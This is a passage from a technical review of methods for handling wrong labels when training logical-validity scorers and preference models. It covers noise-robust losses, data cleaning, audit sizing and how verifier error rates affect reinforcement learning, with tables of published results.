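3. It trains on each pair with the weight βσ(γ − βΓ), where β and γ are fixed settings, so a pair with a larger gap has less influence.

GAPO assumes that wrong labels produce more fragile margins than right ones. Cho and colleagues checked this by reversing 20% of the pairs at random and tracking 2,000 pairs through one pass of training. By the end, reversed pairs had an average weight 16.9% below that of correct pairs. This small difference is equivalent to cutting the share of reversed pairs from 20% to about 17%. Of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% were reversed and about 70% were correct.

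They also ran one of the few tests with errors that depend on the text, using the language model Pythia-2.8B and the HH-RLHF conversations. In one condition they reversed pairs uniformly, and in the other they chose which pairs to reverse by reply length, which created a bias toward shorter replies. The table gives accuracy on test pairs for GAPO, ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), and Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy preferences.

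| Pairs reversed | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, uniform | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 40%, uniform | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 10%, by length | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20%, by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40%, by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Errors that followed length lowered accuracy much more than uniform errors at the same rate. Dr. DPO fell below chance, probably because it had learned the bias toward short replies. GAPO did better at 10% and 20%, but at 40% it was level with ordinary DPO. DPO's accuracy was lower at 10% than at 20%, which suggests that these figures are quite noisy. The length condition is more relevant to validity data, because a simple rule can predict the errors in both.

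Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, discard suspect examples. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each recorded label with the model's predictions for a whole batch. The penalty for matching label i to prediction j is the squared distance between the two texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content) plus the loss of prediction j against label i. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the examples, where κ is one minus the estimated error rate, and chooses the matching with the lowest total penalty. It leaves the examples with the highest matching penalties out of that training step. The method assumes that a wrong label will differ from the labels of similar texts.

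Pan and colleagues turned ratings from three datasets into binary labels and flipped 20% of the training labels, leaving the test labels unchanged. They then trained a small network on embeddings from an existing preference model. The table gives the mean squared error of the scores, so lower is better.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
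| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| SelectiveRM, ignoring text similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the gain comes from discarding examples, since ignoring the similarity between texts reduces it only slightly. Forward correction barely helped, even though its assumption of constant noise rates appears to hold here. With 20% uniform noise, shrinkage toward 0.5 can add up to 0.04 to the squared error, but forward correction reduced the error by only 0.003 to 0.006.

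The paper presents SelectiveRM as a remedy for errors that depend on the text, but its experiments flip labels at fixed rates. The main results use uniform noise, and an additional test uses a different rate for each class. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method can handle translation quirks. Pan and colleagues warn that it may struggle when errors imitate systematic patterns in clean data, which they describe as an adversarial case. A verbalizer that reverses "if" would create such a pattern by accident.

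### Estimating the error rates

An audit is the most reliable way to estimate the rates, but the estimates can be rough. In the audit example, the estimate of ρv was 11% (18 of 162), with a 95% interval of about 7% to 17%.

Another approach estimates the error rates from the scorer's highest and lowest scores. After ordinary training, a text that is certainly valid should score 1 − ρv, and one that is certainly invalid should score ρi. If the highest scores on held-out data are about 0.70 and the lowest about 0.02, the estimates are ρv = 0.30 and ρi = 0.02. This requires some clearly valid and some clearly invalid texts, constant error rates, and a scorer that hasn't memorized its labels. Memorization pushes scores toward 0 and 1, which would put both estimates near 0 even if many labels were wrong.

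Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags examples whose labels conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 39.0% of HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF figure is far above the 10% to 15% that Wu inferred. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 HH-RLHF examples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they seem to have judged each reply on its own. It is hard to predict whether annotators rejected a reply without knowing the alternative, and tools like Cleanlab can't easily tell a hard example from a wrong label. If SelectiveRM used the 39% estimate, it would discard that share of the data.

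A wrong estimate of the noise rate does limited harm when every label is equally likely to be wrong. If 10% of labels are flipped, a text with a 0.9 probability of being valid is labeled valid with probability 0.82. A developer who assumes a noise rate of ε would estimate the true probability as (0.82 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

| Assumed rate | Recovered probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
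| 15% | 0.96 |
| 20% | 1.03, so the score goes to 1 |

Too low an estimate leaves the scorer underconfident, and too high an estimate makes it overconfident. Neither moves a text across the 0.5 threshold.

Swapping the two class rates is worse. Suppose ρv is 11% and ρi is 4%. Without correction, the scorer accepts arguments with a true probability above 0.54. If the developer swaps the rates, the cutoff rises to 0.58, so the correction doubles the error it was supposed to remove. This mistake is easy to make when audit results are reported as shares of each label.

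### How much these methods help pretrained models

In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues found that methods for handling label noise didn't always improve BERT's text classification, and sometimes made it worse.

The newer results are more favorable to some methods, but part of the advantage is unrelated to the added errors. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from UltraFeedback, with one pass over each set. They reversed pairs at a uniform rate and gave the robust loss the true error rate. The figures are win rates, based on GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of the trained models' replies with reference replies.

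| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Robust loss | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The robust loss had no clear advantage over ordinary DPO, even when given the exact error rate. That fits the theory, because uniform errors shrink the margins without changing the order, so the correction has little to repair if the model doesn't memorize. The sigmoid loss leads by 5.2 points on UltraFeedback with 40% of pairs reversed, but it already leads by 3.0 points with none reversed. It may cope better with errors in the original data, or it may just be a better loss for this task. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied only the generated replies, so the differences could also include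 chance variation between training runs.

GAPO's advantage over DPO in the uniform condition has the same problem. It falls from 3.5 points with no reversed pairs to 2.8 with 40% reversed. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, GAPO's advantage over SimPO, whose margin it borrows, fell from 3.6 points on unaltered data to 2.7 with 20% of pairs reversed. Each GAPO training step also takes about twice as long.

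Duan and colleagues change the preference model instead of correcting for errors. Their model, BNRM, represents each reply as a list of nonnegative factors and scores it by their weighted sum. Training penalizes departures from a prior that favors few active factors and few nonzero weights. The calculation doesn't use an error rate. With Gemma-2B-it and 40,000 pairs, they report gains of up to 16.7% over an ordinary preference model when 40% of the labels were wrong. They give a single error rate for each run, so the errors were apparently uniform.

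Here too, part of the gain appeared without any added errors, since BNRM trained on clean data scored 72.5% on RewardBench and the ordinary model scored 64.5%. BNRM's scores also depended less on length. On a set of pairs in which the worse reply was deliberately longer, their correlation with length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model. BNRM could therefore make a validity scorer rely less on clues like argument length. But a validity scorer has to use the meaning of "if", and BNRM's preference for few factors does nothing to favor the correct reading over the reversed one.

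### Why a uniform correction leaves a quirk in place

In the example with 100,000 arguments, 2.6% of all labels are wrong, and an ordinary scorer gives a probability of 0.35 to the right answer in the 4,000 arguments that depend on a mid-sentence "if". If the developer corrects for uniform noise of 2.6%, this becomes

(0.35 − 0.026) / (1 − 2 × 0.026) = 0.34

The scorer still gets all 4,000 arguments wrong, and is slightly more confident about them. Assuming a higher rate of wrong labels increases this confidence, because the correction moves every score away from 0.5. At an assumed rate of 10%, the scorer gives the right answer a probability of 0.31. A scorer trained with a symmetric loss also follows the majority of the labels, so it gives the same wrong verdicts.

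Discarding suspect examples can do more harm. In this group, a correct label has a loss of −log 0.35, or 1.05, while a wrong one has a loss of 0.43. The other 96,000 arguments have a loss near zero. A developer who discarded the 2.6% of examples with the highest loss would remove all 1,400 correct labels from the group and 1,200 of the wrong ones, so the group's remaining labels would all be wrong.

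The correction does work if the developer knows the error rate for this group, which is 65%:

(0.35 − 0.65) / (1 − 2 × 0.65) = 1

The robust loss then weights the recorded label by −1.17 and the opposite label by 2.17, so it mostly trains on reversed labels. The developer has to apply this loss only to arguments whose verdict depends on the conditional. Other arguments may contain the same phrase but have correct labels, and the correction would make those labels wrong.

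Estimating the group's rate of wrong labels requires a targeted audit. If 26 of 40 checked arguments have wrong labels, the 95% interval is 49.5% to 78%, so the developer can't rule out that most labels are right. With 39 wrong out of 60, the interval is 52% to 76%. Groups with a rate close to 50% are much harder to correct, because their labels carry almost no information and the loss weights become large. At 55%, for example, the weights are −4.5 and 5.5.

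The developer could also add the checked arguments to the training data, but 60 correct labels would have little effect against 2,600 wrong ones. Each would have to count about 21 times before the correct labels outnumbered the wrong ones. Counting each 100 times would raise the probability of the right answer to 0.74, but the scorer might just memorize those 60 arguments.

### Whether a stronger starting model can recover the rule

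A strong pretrained model may already read "if" correctly and keep doing so despite the wrong labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained large models on labels from much smaller ones, and the large models generally became more accurate than the labels. With an extra term in the loss, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Preference models improved much less on their labels.

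The extra term rewards the model for confidence in its own answers. In a simplified version, the training target for each example is a mixture of the recorded label, with weight 1 − α, and the model's currently preferred answer, with weight α. With α = 0.5, the average target for the right answer in the "if" group depends on how the model reads "if" at that moment:

- If it reads "if" correctly, the target is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.675, so training supports the correct reading.
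- If it has already learned the reversal, the target is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.175, so training reinforces the mistake.

The method can therefore protect an ability the model already has, provided α is above about 0.23, but it can't restore one that training has overwritten. The developer would have to check the untrained model on minimal pairs with "if" and "only if", then use the method from the start of training.

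More recent results don't show that a larger model is enough by itself. Pan and colleagues repeated their PKU-SafeRLHF test, with 20% of training labels flipped, on embeddings from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

| Model | Ordinary training | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| 14 billion | 0.083 | 0.061 |
| 72 billion | 0.078 | 0.056 |

With ordinary training, using a model ten times larger reduced the squared error by about 10%, while changing the training method reduced it by 24% for the smallest model. Pan and colleagues kept the language models fixed and trained only a small network on top, so the larger model's pretraining could do little to offset the wrong labels. The 2025 PaTaRM experiment trained the whole model, which regained some accuracy even with half of the preferences reversed, but those reversals were random.

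Labels that consistently reverse "if" are harder to keep a model from learning than scattered mistakes, because a strong model can easily predict the reversal. Whatever BERT already knew about subjects and objects didn't prevent it from doing badly on the HANS tests. Current models are far more capable than BERT, which may help them keep the correct reading of "if" but also makes them quicker to learn a consistent rule from a few thousand labels.

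## Finding, removing and correcting wrong labels

Changing the loss does not remove a consistent quirk, so removing one usually requires fixing the data. The options include automatic checks on every argument, human review and a new verbalizer. Most of the evidence is about whether cleaning improves labels or formulas. A few studies also train models on the cleaned data, but none trains a validity scorer.

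### Formalizing the text again

The check that takes the least work is to have a language model translate the text of each argument into new formulas without seeing the original formula. A prover then tests the new formulas, and if its verdict differs from the argument's label, the label is suspect.

The developer could instead compare the new formulas with the old ones. In propositional logic, *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) counts two formulas as equivalent if they have the same truth value under every assignment. But a wrong formula often leaves the verdict unchanged, so this comparison would flag many arguments whose labels are right.

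Pei, Du and Jin (2025) built a system of this kind, *FoVer*, which shares only its name with the method Kamoi and colleagues used to train scorers on symbols. A language model writes the argument as a Python function for the solver Z3, listing the premises, some definitions and, optionally, unstated common knowledge. The system checks that the premises don't contradict each other and that the conclusion isn't among the added assumptions. Z3 then tests whether the premises are consistent with the conclusion and, separately, with its negation. If they are consistent with both, the answer is Unknown.

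Pei and colleagues tested the system on 200 questions from ProofWriter, a dataset of facts and rules that a program generated in simple English. With GPT-4o as the translator, the system matched 95.5% of the labels. Six of the nine failures came from functions that didn't run. In the other three, the label was Unknown but Z3 found a definite answer.

When they examined similar cases in the development data, Z3 was right. ProofWriter's generator had apparently applied its rules only forwards. Given "If the alarm sounds, the door is locked" and "The door is not locked", such a generator wouldn't infer that the alarm is silent, so it would label that conclusion Unknown. A two-way scorer counts Unknown as invalid, so this would be a false-invalid label. Because the text matches its formula, comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error, but running a complete solver can.

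They also ran every question for each set of rules, usually 10 to 20. Of the 197 sets that ran, 40 had at least one question where Z3 gave a definite answer and the label was Unknown. A "relaxed" score that counts all such answers as correct reaches 100%, but that isn't evidence that all of these labels were wrong.

FOLIO was much harder. The best version, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disagreed with the label or failed to run on about 49 of 203 conclusions, nearly three times the 17 labels that Brunello and colleagues corrected. One disagreement revealed a wrong label. The conclusion was labelled False, but it was an "if…then" statement whose two parts were both false, which makes it true. The GPT-4o and Claude versions both answered True. In another case, only the GPT-4o version contradicted the label, and it had mistranslated the text.

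On the FOLIO problems that ran, adding common knowledge raised Claude's accuracy from 74.9% to 81.1%. In one problem, for example, the formulas state that Lily is a customer, but the text doesn't. The developer should also run the check without these additions, because an argument that needs them is invalid under a strict convention.

### Asking whether the text and formula agree

A model can also judge the existing translation. In Brunello and colleagues' verdict-and-refinement task, a model receives a sentence, a formula and the meanings of the formula's predicates. It answers "yes" if the formula is right, "no" if it is wrong, and "?" if the model is unsure or the sentence is ambiguous. After "no" or "?", it proposes a replacement formula.

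They tried two pipelines. In one, the model judges the dataset's own formula. In the other, it translates the sentence from scratch and judges its own translation. The first generally worked better, so the results below use it.

People then review the entries in order of risk, starting with any unreadable outputs, then "?", "no" and "yes". To measure how much checking this saves, Brunello and colleagues simulated a reviewer who corrects every faulty entry without making mistakes. The table shows how much of each dataset this reviewer had to check before 90% of the formulas were right.

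| Starting formulas and review order | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | over 76% | 76% |
| Gemma's new translations, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Gemma's verdicts and replacements, riskiest first | under 20% | 5% |

Better ordering explains only part of the reduction in review work. Initially, 57.5% of the FOLIO entries were right, so even a reviewer who checked only wrong entries would have to correct 32.5% of the dataset to reach 90%. The share needing review can fall below 20% only because many of Gemma's replacements were already right.

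Accepting the replacements unchecked would still be risky. Across three models and three datasets, the resulting formula was right 93% of the time after "yes", 51% after "no" and 28% after "?".

Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. Its "yes" group contained about half of the entries and was over 97% accurate, so it probably included at most about 4 of the 117 faulty formulas. Weaker models were less useful. With GPT-4o-mini, the reviewer had to check about 46% of FOLIO. Telling Gemma to be cautious or to assume the formula was wrong made the ordering worse. On control data from the Grade Grinder Corpus, which had no wrong formulas, the pipeline introduced errors into at most 5% of entries. Brunello and colleagues recommend testing a model on a small calibration set before relying on its verdicts for new data.

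The savings may not carry over to validity labels. Finding the few errors in a dataset whose labels are already 92% accurate is a different problem from raising accuracy from 57.5% to 90%. Real reviewers also make mistakes.

*FOL-Proof* avoids this by using a hand-built grammar of English instead of a language model. The grammar produces the possible analyses of a sentence, a program turns them into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the proposed formula is equivalent to any of them. For "Every student read a book", the system therefore accepts a formula whether or not it requires every student to have read the same book. If the system finds no match, it rejects the formula only if the search was complete, and otherwise abstains. The grammar is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model, but it doesn't support every construction, so the sentences it can't handle need another check.

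### Ranking examples by the scorer's disagreement

*Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method that needs only the labels and a scorer's predictions. For a validity scorer, it works roughly as follows.

1. Split the data into several parts, and score each part with a scorer trained on the others.
2. Take all the arguments labeled "valid" and average the probability of "valid" that the scorer gives them. This average is the threshold for "valid". Do the same for "invalid".
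3. Flag an argument if the probability of the opposite label reaches that label's threshold.

The method assumes that error rates depend only on an argument's true class, which isn't true of errors caused by a translation quirk. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) explains that errors in the scorer's probabilities can also make the method miss wrong labels.

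Both problems arise in the example with 100,000 arguments, where 4,000 depend on a mid-sentence "if" and 2,600 of those have wrong labels. Suppose the two labels are equally common, the errors affect valid and invalid arguments equally, and the scorer is certain and correct about every other argument. If the scorer matches the label frequencies among the "if" arguments, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.65 for each of them. Both thresholds are then about 0.98, so the method flags nothing.

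The result is worse if the scorer is overconfident and gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99. The thresholds are still slightly below 0.99, so the method flags the 1,400 correct labels in the group and none of the 2,600 wrong ones. Dropping the flagged arguments leaves only wrong labels in the group, and flipping their labels makes all 4,000 wrong. Splitting the data doesn't prevent this, because every part contains the reversed conditionals.

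The ranking would be much more useful if the scorer were trained on data from a different source, such as arguments written with templates whose logic people had checked. If a scorer handled "if" correctly, its scores would conflict with the 2,600 wrong labels instead.

Cleaning can become circular, as it did in *RLTHF* (2025), which presents a method for choosing the preference pairs that people should label. The researchers trained a preference model on all the original labels in HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, another preference dataset, then flipped the labels that contradicted its predictions (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR). They used the resulting labels as the ground truth for all their experiments.

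A language model trained on the flipped labels improved more than one trained on the originals, which the paper presents as evidence that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. That is plausible for scattered human mistakes. But in the "if" group, the same procedure would make every label wrong, and a scorer that reversed "if" would then match all the new labels.

### Dropping or relabeling a suspect

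Suppose a share e of the labels for some pattern are wrong, and a checker misjudges a share m of the same arguments, independently of the label errors. If the developer replaces the labels with the checker's verdicts, a share m of them will be wrong. If the developer drops every disputed argument, the share of wrong labels among the rest is

em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − m))

This is smaller than m whenever most of the original labels are right (e below one half), so dropping then gives cleaner labels than relabeling. With e = 5% and m = 10%, relabeling leaves 10% of the labels wrong, while dropping discards 14% of the arguments and leaves 0.6% of the remaining labels wrong.

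In the "if" group, e is 65%, so relabeling is better.

| Checker's error rate | Wrong labels left after dropping | Right labels left | Share wrong after dropping | Share wrong after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,400 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 520 | 1,120 | 32% | 20% |
| 40% | 1,040 | 840 | 55% | 40% |
| 100% | 2,600 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Dropping disputed labels can still work here. If a checker finds 80% of the 2,600 wrong labels and disputes none of the correct ones, 520 wrong labels and 1,400 correct ones remain, so 27% of the remaining labels are wrong. An ideal scorer trained on them would give the right answer a probability of 0.73 and read "if" correctly again. Even if the checker also disputed 20% of the correct labels, as in the table, most of the remaining labels would be correct.

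With these numbers, dropping restores the correct rule if the checker's error rate is below 35%, and relabeling restores it if the error rate is below 50%. A checker that always reverses "if" has an error rate of 100% in this group and does the same damage as an overconfident scorer trained on the original labels.

Suppose the other 96,000 labels are all right, but the checker also disputes 3% of them and is wrong about 20% of the "if" arguments. Relabeling every disputed argument would correct 2,080 labels but spoil 3,160, raising the total number of wrong labels from 2,600 to 3,680. If the new errors were scattered, the ideal scorer's accuracy would still rise from 96% to 100%, because most labels for every kind of argument would now be right. If the checker's mistakes were concentrated in some other pattern, the scorer could learn that pattern in place of the original one.

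A better approach would be to relabel only the patterns where an audit finds most labels wrong, and to drop disputed arguments elsewhere. In this example, that leaves 800 wrong labels, all in the "if" group, and discards 2,880 correct examples.

### Human review and rewriting

The checker in this example disputes 5,240 arguments, but people can find the quirk without reading them all. It disputes 59% of the "if" group and 3% of everything else, so a table of dispute rates by phrase would point to the problem. Reviewers could then use the audit procedure to read a few dozen arguments from that group before deciding what to do with the rest.

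For an individual argument, the choice depends on what is wrong:

- If the text has one defensible reading and the label contradicts it, change the label.
- If the dataset needs that formula pattern, rewrite the sentence to match the formula and keep the original label.
- If the text is ambiguous, spell out the intended reading, for example by adding "but not both", and check the label again.
- If the premises contradict each other or the reviewers can't agree on a verdict, drop the argument.

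Pei and colleagues found ProofWriter problems with contradictory premises, which changing a single label can't repair.

Repairing the verbalizer takes more work but prevents it from repeating the error. The formulas and their labels are already correct, so the developer only has to regenerate the faulty text. A fixed template such as "If A, then B" would remove the reversals, but the training data would then contain no conditionals with "if" in the middle. The new data should also include correctly written sentences such as "The door is locked if the alarm sounds", in both valid and invalid arguments. The developer should then audit the new text, because the repaired verbalizer may have other faults.

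Asking a model to try again may not be enough. In *FOL-Proof*, where models tried to repair faulty formulas, feedback raised the repair rate from 4.8% to 22.8%. Showing them the closest formula derived from the grammar raised it only to 62.6%, even though that nearly gave them the answer. A model might be better or worse at repairing sentences than formulas, but the developer should check its output either way.

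### Hard examples that cleaning removes

Automatic checks tend to flag long arguments because each sentence is another chance for a translation error. If a checker mistranslates 5% of sentences independently, it makes at least one error in 14% of three-sentence arguments and 40% of ten-sentence arguments. Not every error changes the verdict, but a filter that requires every translation to match would remove many correctly labeled long arguments.

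Brunello and colleagues raise the same concern about training only on the "yes" group. Doing so would halve the dataset and could remove a disproportionate number of the hardest entries.

Comparing verdicts can also unbalance the labels, because a random misreading is often more likely to make a valid argument invalid than the reverse. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 long arguments, half of them valid, and the filter removes 40% of the valid ones but only 5% of the invalid ones. Of the 775 that remain, 61% are invalid, so a scorer could learn to mark down long arguments even though every remaining label is right. The developer should compare the balance of labels before and after filtering, for each length and formula pattern. If it has shifted, people can review some of the removed arguments and restore those with correct labels.

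### Whether cleaning improves the trained model

The closest evidence on trained scorers comes from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labeled the steps of math solutions automatically, using two methods. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model completes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right final answer. In the other method, a language model judges each step directly.

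The consensus filter keeps a solution only if both methods agree on where the error is, and it kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions. The table compares scorers trained on unfiltered labels. The ProcessBench column gives the average score for locating errors, and the last column gives the share of correct answers when the scorer picks the best of eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench | Best of eight |
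|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

On ProcessBench, the scorer trained on the filtered data clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. There is therefore little sign that filtering for agreement between the two sources produced a better scorer than using the judge alone. Filtering reduced training time, but the judge still had to read all 860,000 solutions. Training on a random 40% of the judge's labels would show whether the filter chose better examples or the full dataset was larger than necessary.

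Monte Carlo labels also seem to have made the scorer too strict on hard problems. On the two hardest sets in ProcessBench, it accepted only 41% and 54% of the correct solutions, compared with 97% and 95% for the scorer trained on the judge's labels. A likely reason is that a model may fail all eight attempts even from a correct step, which then gets a false-invalid label.

The three sources rank in the opposite order on the best-of-eight test, where filtering made little difference. The gaps are small, and Zhang and colleagues also fault the test for rewarding a scorer that chooses a right answer even if the steps are wrong. A developer who looked only at final answers could therefore miss the benefit of better step labels.

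Cleaning can also make a trained model worse. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned version and scored the trained models' replies with a separate preference model. In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the average score was lower than with no cleaning. Only one method raised the average score on all four datasets. It removed the pairs whose labels contradicted the scores of a majority of six public preference models.

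Removing disputed pairs scored higher than flipping them in 16 of 20 comparisons. That fits the formula above if most of the original labels were right. By contrast, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that flipping the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength improved a preference model on validation data. Both results can hold if most of the labels in that 20% were wrong.

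Some of the differences Yeh and Li found are hard to attribute to label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that a majority of the six models disputed raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5, but removing only the pairs that all six disputed lowered it to 3.3. Chance differences between training runs may be large.

These experiments measure the trained model but don't establish how many labels the cleaning corrected. The work on FOLIO, MALLS and ProofWriter checks labels or formulas but doesn't retrain a scorer. To test how correcting validity labels affects a scorer, a developer could audit the labels before and after cleaning, then train scorers on the original data, the cleaned data and a random subset of the original data the same size as the cleaned set.

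All three scorers need to be tested on the same human-checked set. A scorer that has learned the reversal gets an unfair advantage on uncleaned held-out labels, so a successful cleaning could look like a failure. The automatic checker used to clean the training set can't safely replace human review of the test set, because any misreading it shares with the verbalizer would remain in both the training and test sets.

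## Deciding whether the scorer is reliable enough for its use

A scorer that ranks arguments well may still filter them poorly, and a scorer that filters well may still be a bad reward for training another model. The developer should decide how the scorer will be used, then set the pass mark for that use before looking at any results.

| Use | What to measure | Label fault that does most harm |
|---|---|---|
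| Ranking candidate arguments | How often the top-ranked candidate is valid | A quirk that reverses the order for some phrases |
| Rejecting below a threshold | False rejections and false acceptances at that threshold, by pattern | Unequal error rates for valid and invalid arguments, which shift the threshold |
| Reporting a probability | Calibration, overall and by pattern | Any label errors, even uniform ones |
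| Rewarding a model in training | False acceptances among that model's own arguments, throughout training | A false-valid quirk that the model can reproduce |

All four measures need clean labels. A learned quirk is a danger in every row, but the other faults matter only for some uses.

### What an average can hide

When a scorer is used for ranking, the share of valid–invalid pairs it orders correctly can be misleading. Suppose 1% of invalid arguments contain a phrase that makes them score higher than any valid argument. The scorer then gets only 1% of pairs wrong because of the phrase. But if a user picks the highest-scoring of 64 candidates, half of them invalid, there is a 28% chance (1 − 0.99³²) that at least one contains the phrase and the user picks an invalid argument. The test should use as many candidates as users will.

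When a scorer accepts arguments above a threshold, the share of accepted arguments that are invalid depends on how many of the incoming ones are valid. If a scorer accepts 95% of valid arguments and 5% of invalid ones, 5% of the accepted arguments are invalid when half of the incoming ones are valid, but 32% are invalid when only a tenth of the incoming ones are valid. Someone who filters text from a weak model therefore needs a much lower false-acceptance rate than someone who checks an expert's work.

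High scores need a separate check when they are used as probabilities, because users will rely on them most. If 200 arguments have an average score of 0.97 and 190 of them are valid, the 95% interval for the true share of valid arguments is 91% to 97%, so the average score could be accurate or as much as 6 points too high.

### How many clean arguments a test needs

Suppose a scorer rejects none of 60 clean valid arguments of one type. If its false-rejection rate were 5%, this would happen with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, but not that it is much lower. In general, with no failures in n arguments, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 arguments with no failures.

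The zero-failure test is also hard on good scorers. One with a true rate of 2% would pass it only 30% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures and give the same protection:

| Valid arguments of one type | False rejections allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 5% | At a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 208 | 5 | 5% | 76% |

These figures hold only if the arguments are independent and the developer runs the test once. Sixty copies of one template with different nouns are not independent. If ten versions of a scorer all had a true error rate of 5% and each was tested on a fresh set of 60 arguments, there would be a 38% chance that at least one passed.

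A learned quirk is much easier to detect if the developer knows which argument patterns to test. If a scorer misjudges at least half of the arguments with a given pattern, testing five of them will reveal a mistake 97% of the time. But a random test set may not include any, since a pattern that makes up 0.5% of arguments will be absent from 22% of random test sets of 300. It's therefore best to include a few arguments for every pattern and save the larger samples for patterns where even a small error rate would cause problems.

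### How reward errors weaken training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem and an automatic checker, the verifier, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. A validity scorer with a threshold can serve as the verifier. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of invalid arguments it rewards, and its false-negative rate (FNR), also called the false-rejection rate, is the share of valid arguments it doesn't reward.

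A valid argument earns 1 − FNR on average, and an invalid one earns FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, J is 0.7. The common training method GRPO subtracts the average reward of all answers to the same problem, so only differences between answers matter, and the errors shrink the training signal to 70% of its clean size. At J = 0 the rewards contain no information about validity, and below 0 they favor invalid arguments. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the factor somewhat.)

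As with the noise formula for labels, this result holds only if the two error rates are constant.

Cai and colleagues trained four small models on math problems and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks with five random seeds. All four models scored higher when trained with a rule-based checker, which mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, than with a language-model judge. A Llama model scored 12.6% before training, 8.7% after training with the judge, and 15.9% after training with the checker.

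They then used a small second model to recheck some rejected answers and estimate the FNR, and used that estimate to correct the training signal. This raised the Llama model to 17.3% and improved on the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points across the four models. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization. If a developer replaces each reward r with (r − FPR)/J before normalization, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the change.

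In another test, they injected errors with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. J was positive for both formats, so simple theory predicts slower learning, but the uncorrected model fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With correction, it reached 31% to 32%. The false-positive rate was the same for every format, so the model could not earn undeserved rewards by using a particular format or phrase.

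### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. They used 374 training problems and 90 validation problems, each with three unit tests. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to invert every test result for all 16 answers. They ran each setting with 3 to 6 seeds. The scores below are the average best reward on the correct tests. A perfect score is 1, and the untrained model scored 0.487.

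| Problems inverted | Best reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 |
| 20% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.599 |

At two fixed late checkpoints, the average loss was under 1 point for noise up to 20%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss of a few points is possible.

They also varied the two error rates separately, in a grid of 25 settings:

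| FNR | FPR 5% | FPR 15% | FPR 30% | FPR 40% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
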